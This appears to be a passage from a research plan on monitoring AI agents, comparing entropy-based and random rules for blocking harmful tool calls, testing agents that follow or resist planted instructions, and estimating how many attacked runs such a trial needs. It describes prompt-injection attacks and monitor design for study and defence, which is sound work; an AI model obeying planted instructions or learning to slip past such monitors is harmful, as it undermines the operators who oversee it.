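The low-entropy rule should prevent more harmful calls than the random one if falling entropy warns of harm, but the high-entropy rule should do better if low entropy marks safe behaviour. The trial needs at least two agents, one that usually follows planted instructions and one that usually resists them, because the better rule could differ between them. The classifier shows what an operator could achieve by judging the call's content.

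If attacks succeeded 20% of the time under the random rule and 15% under an entropy rule, such a trial would need about 900 attacked runs per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
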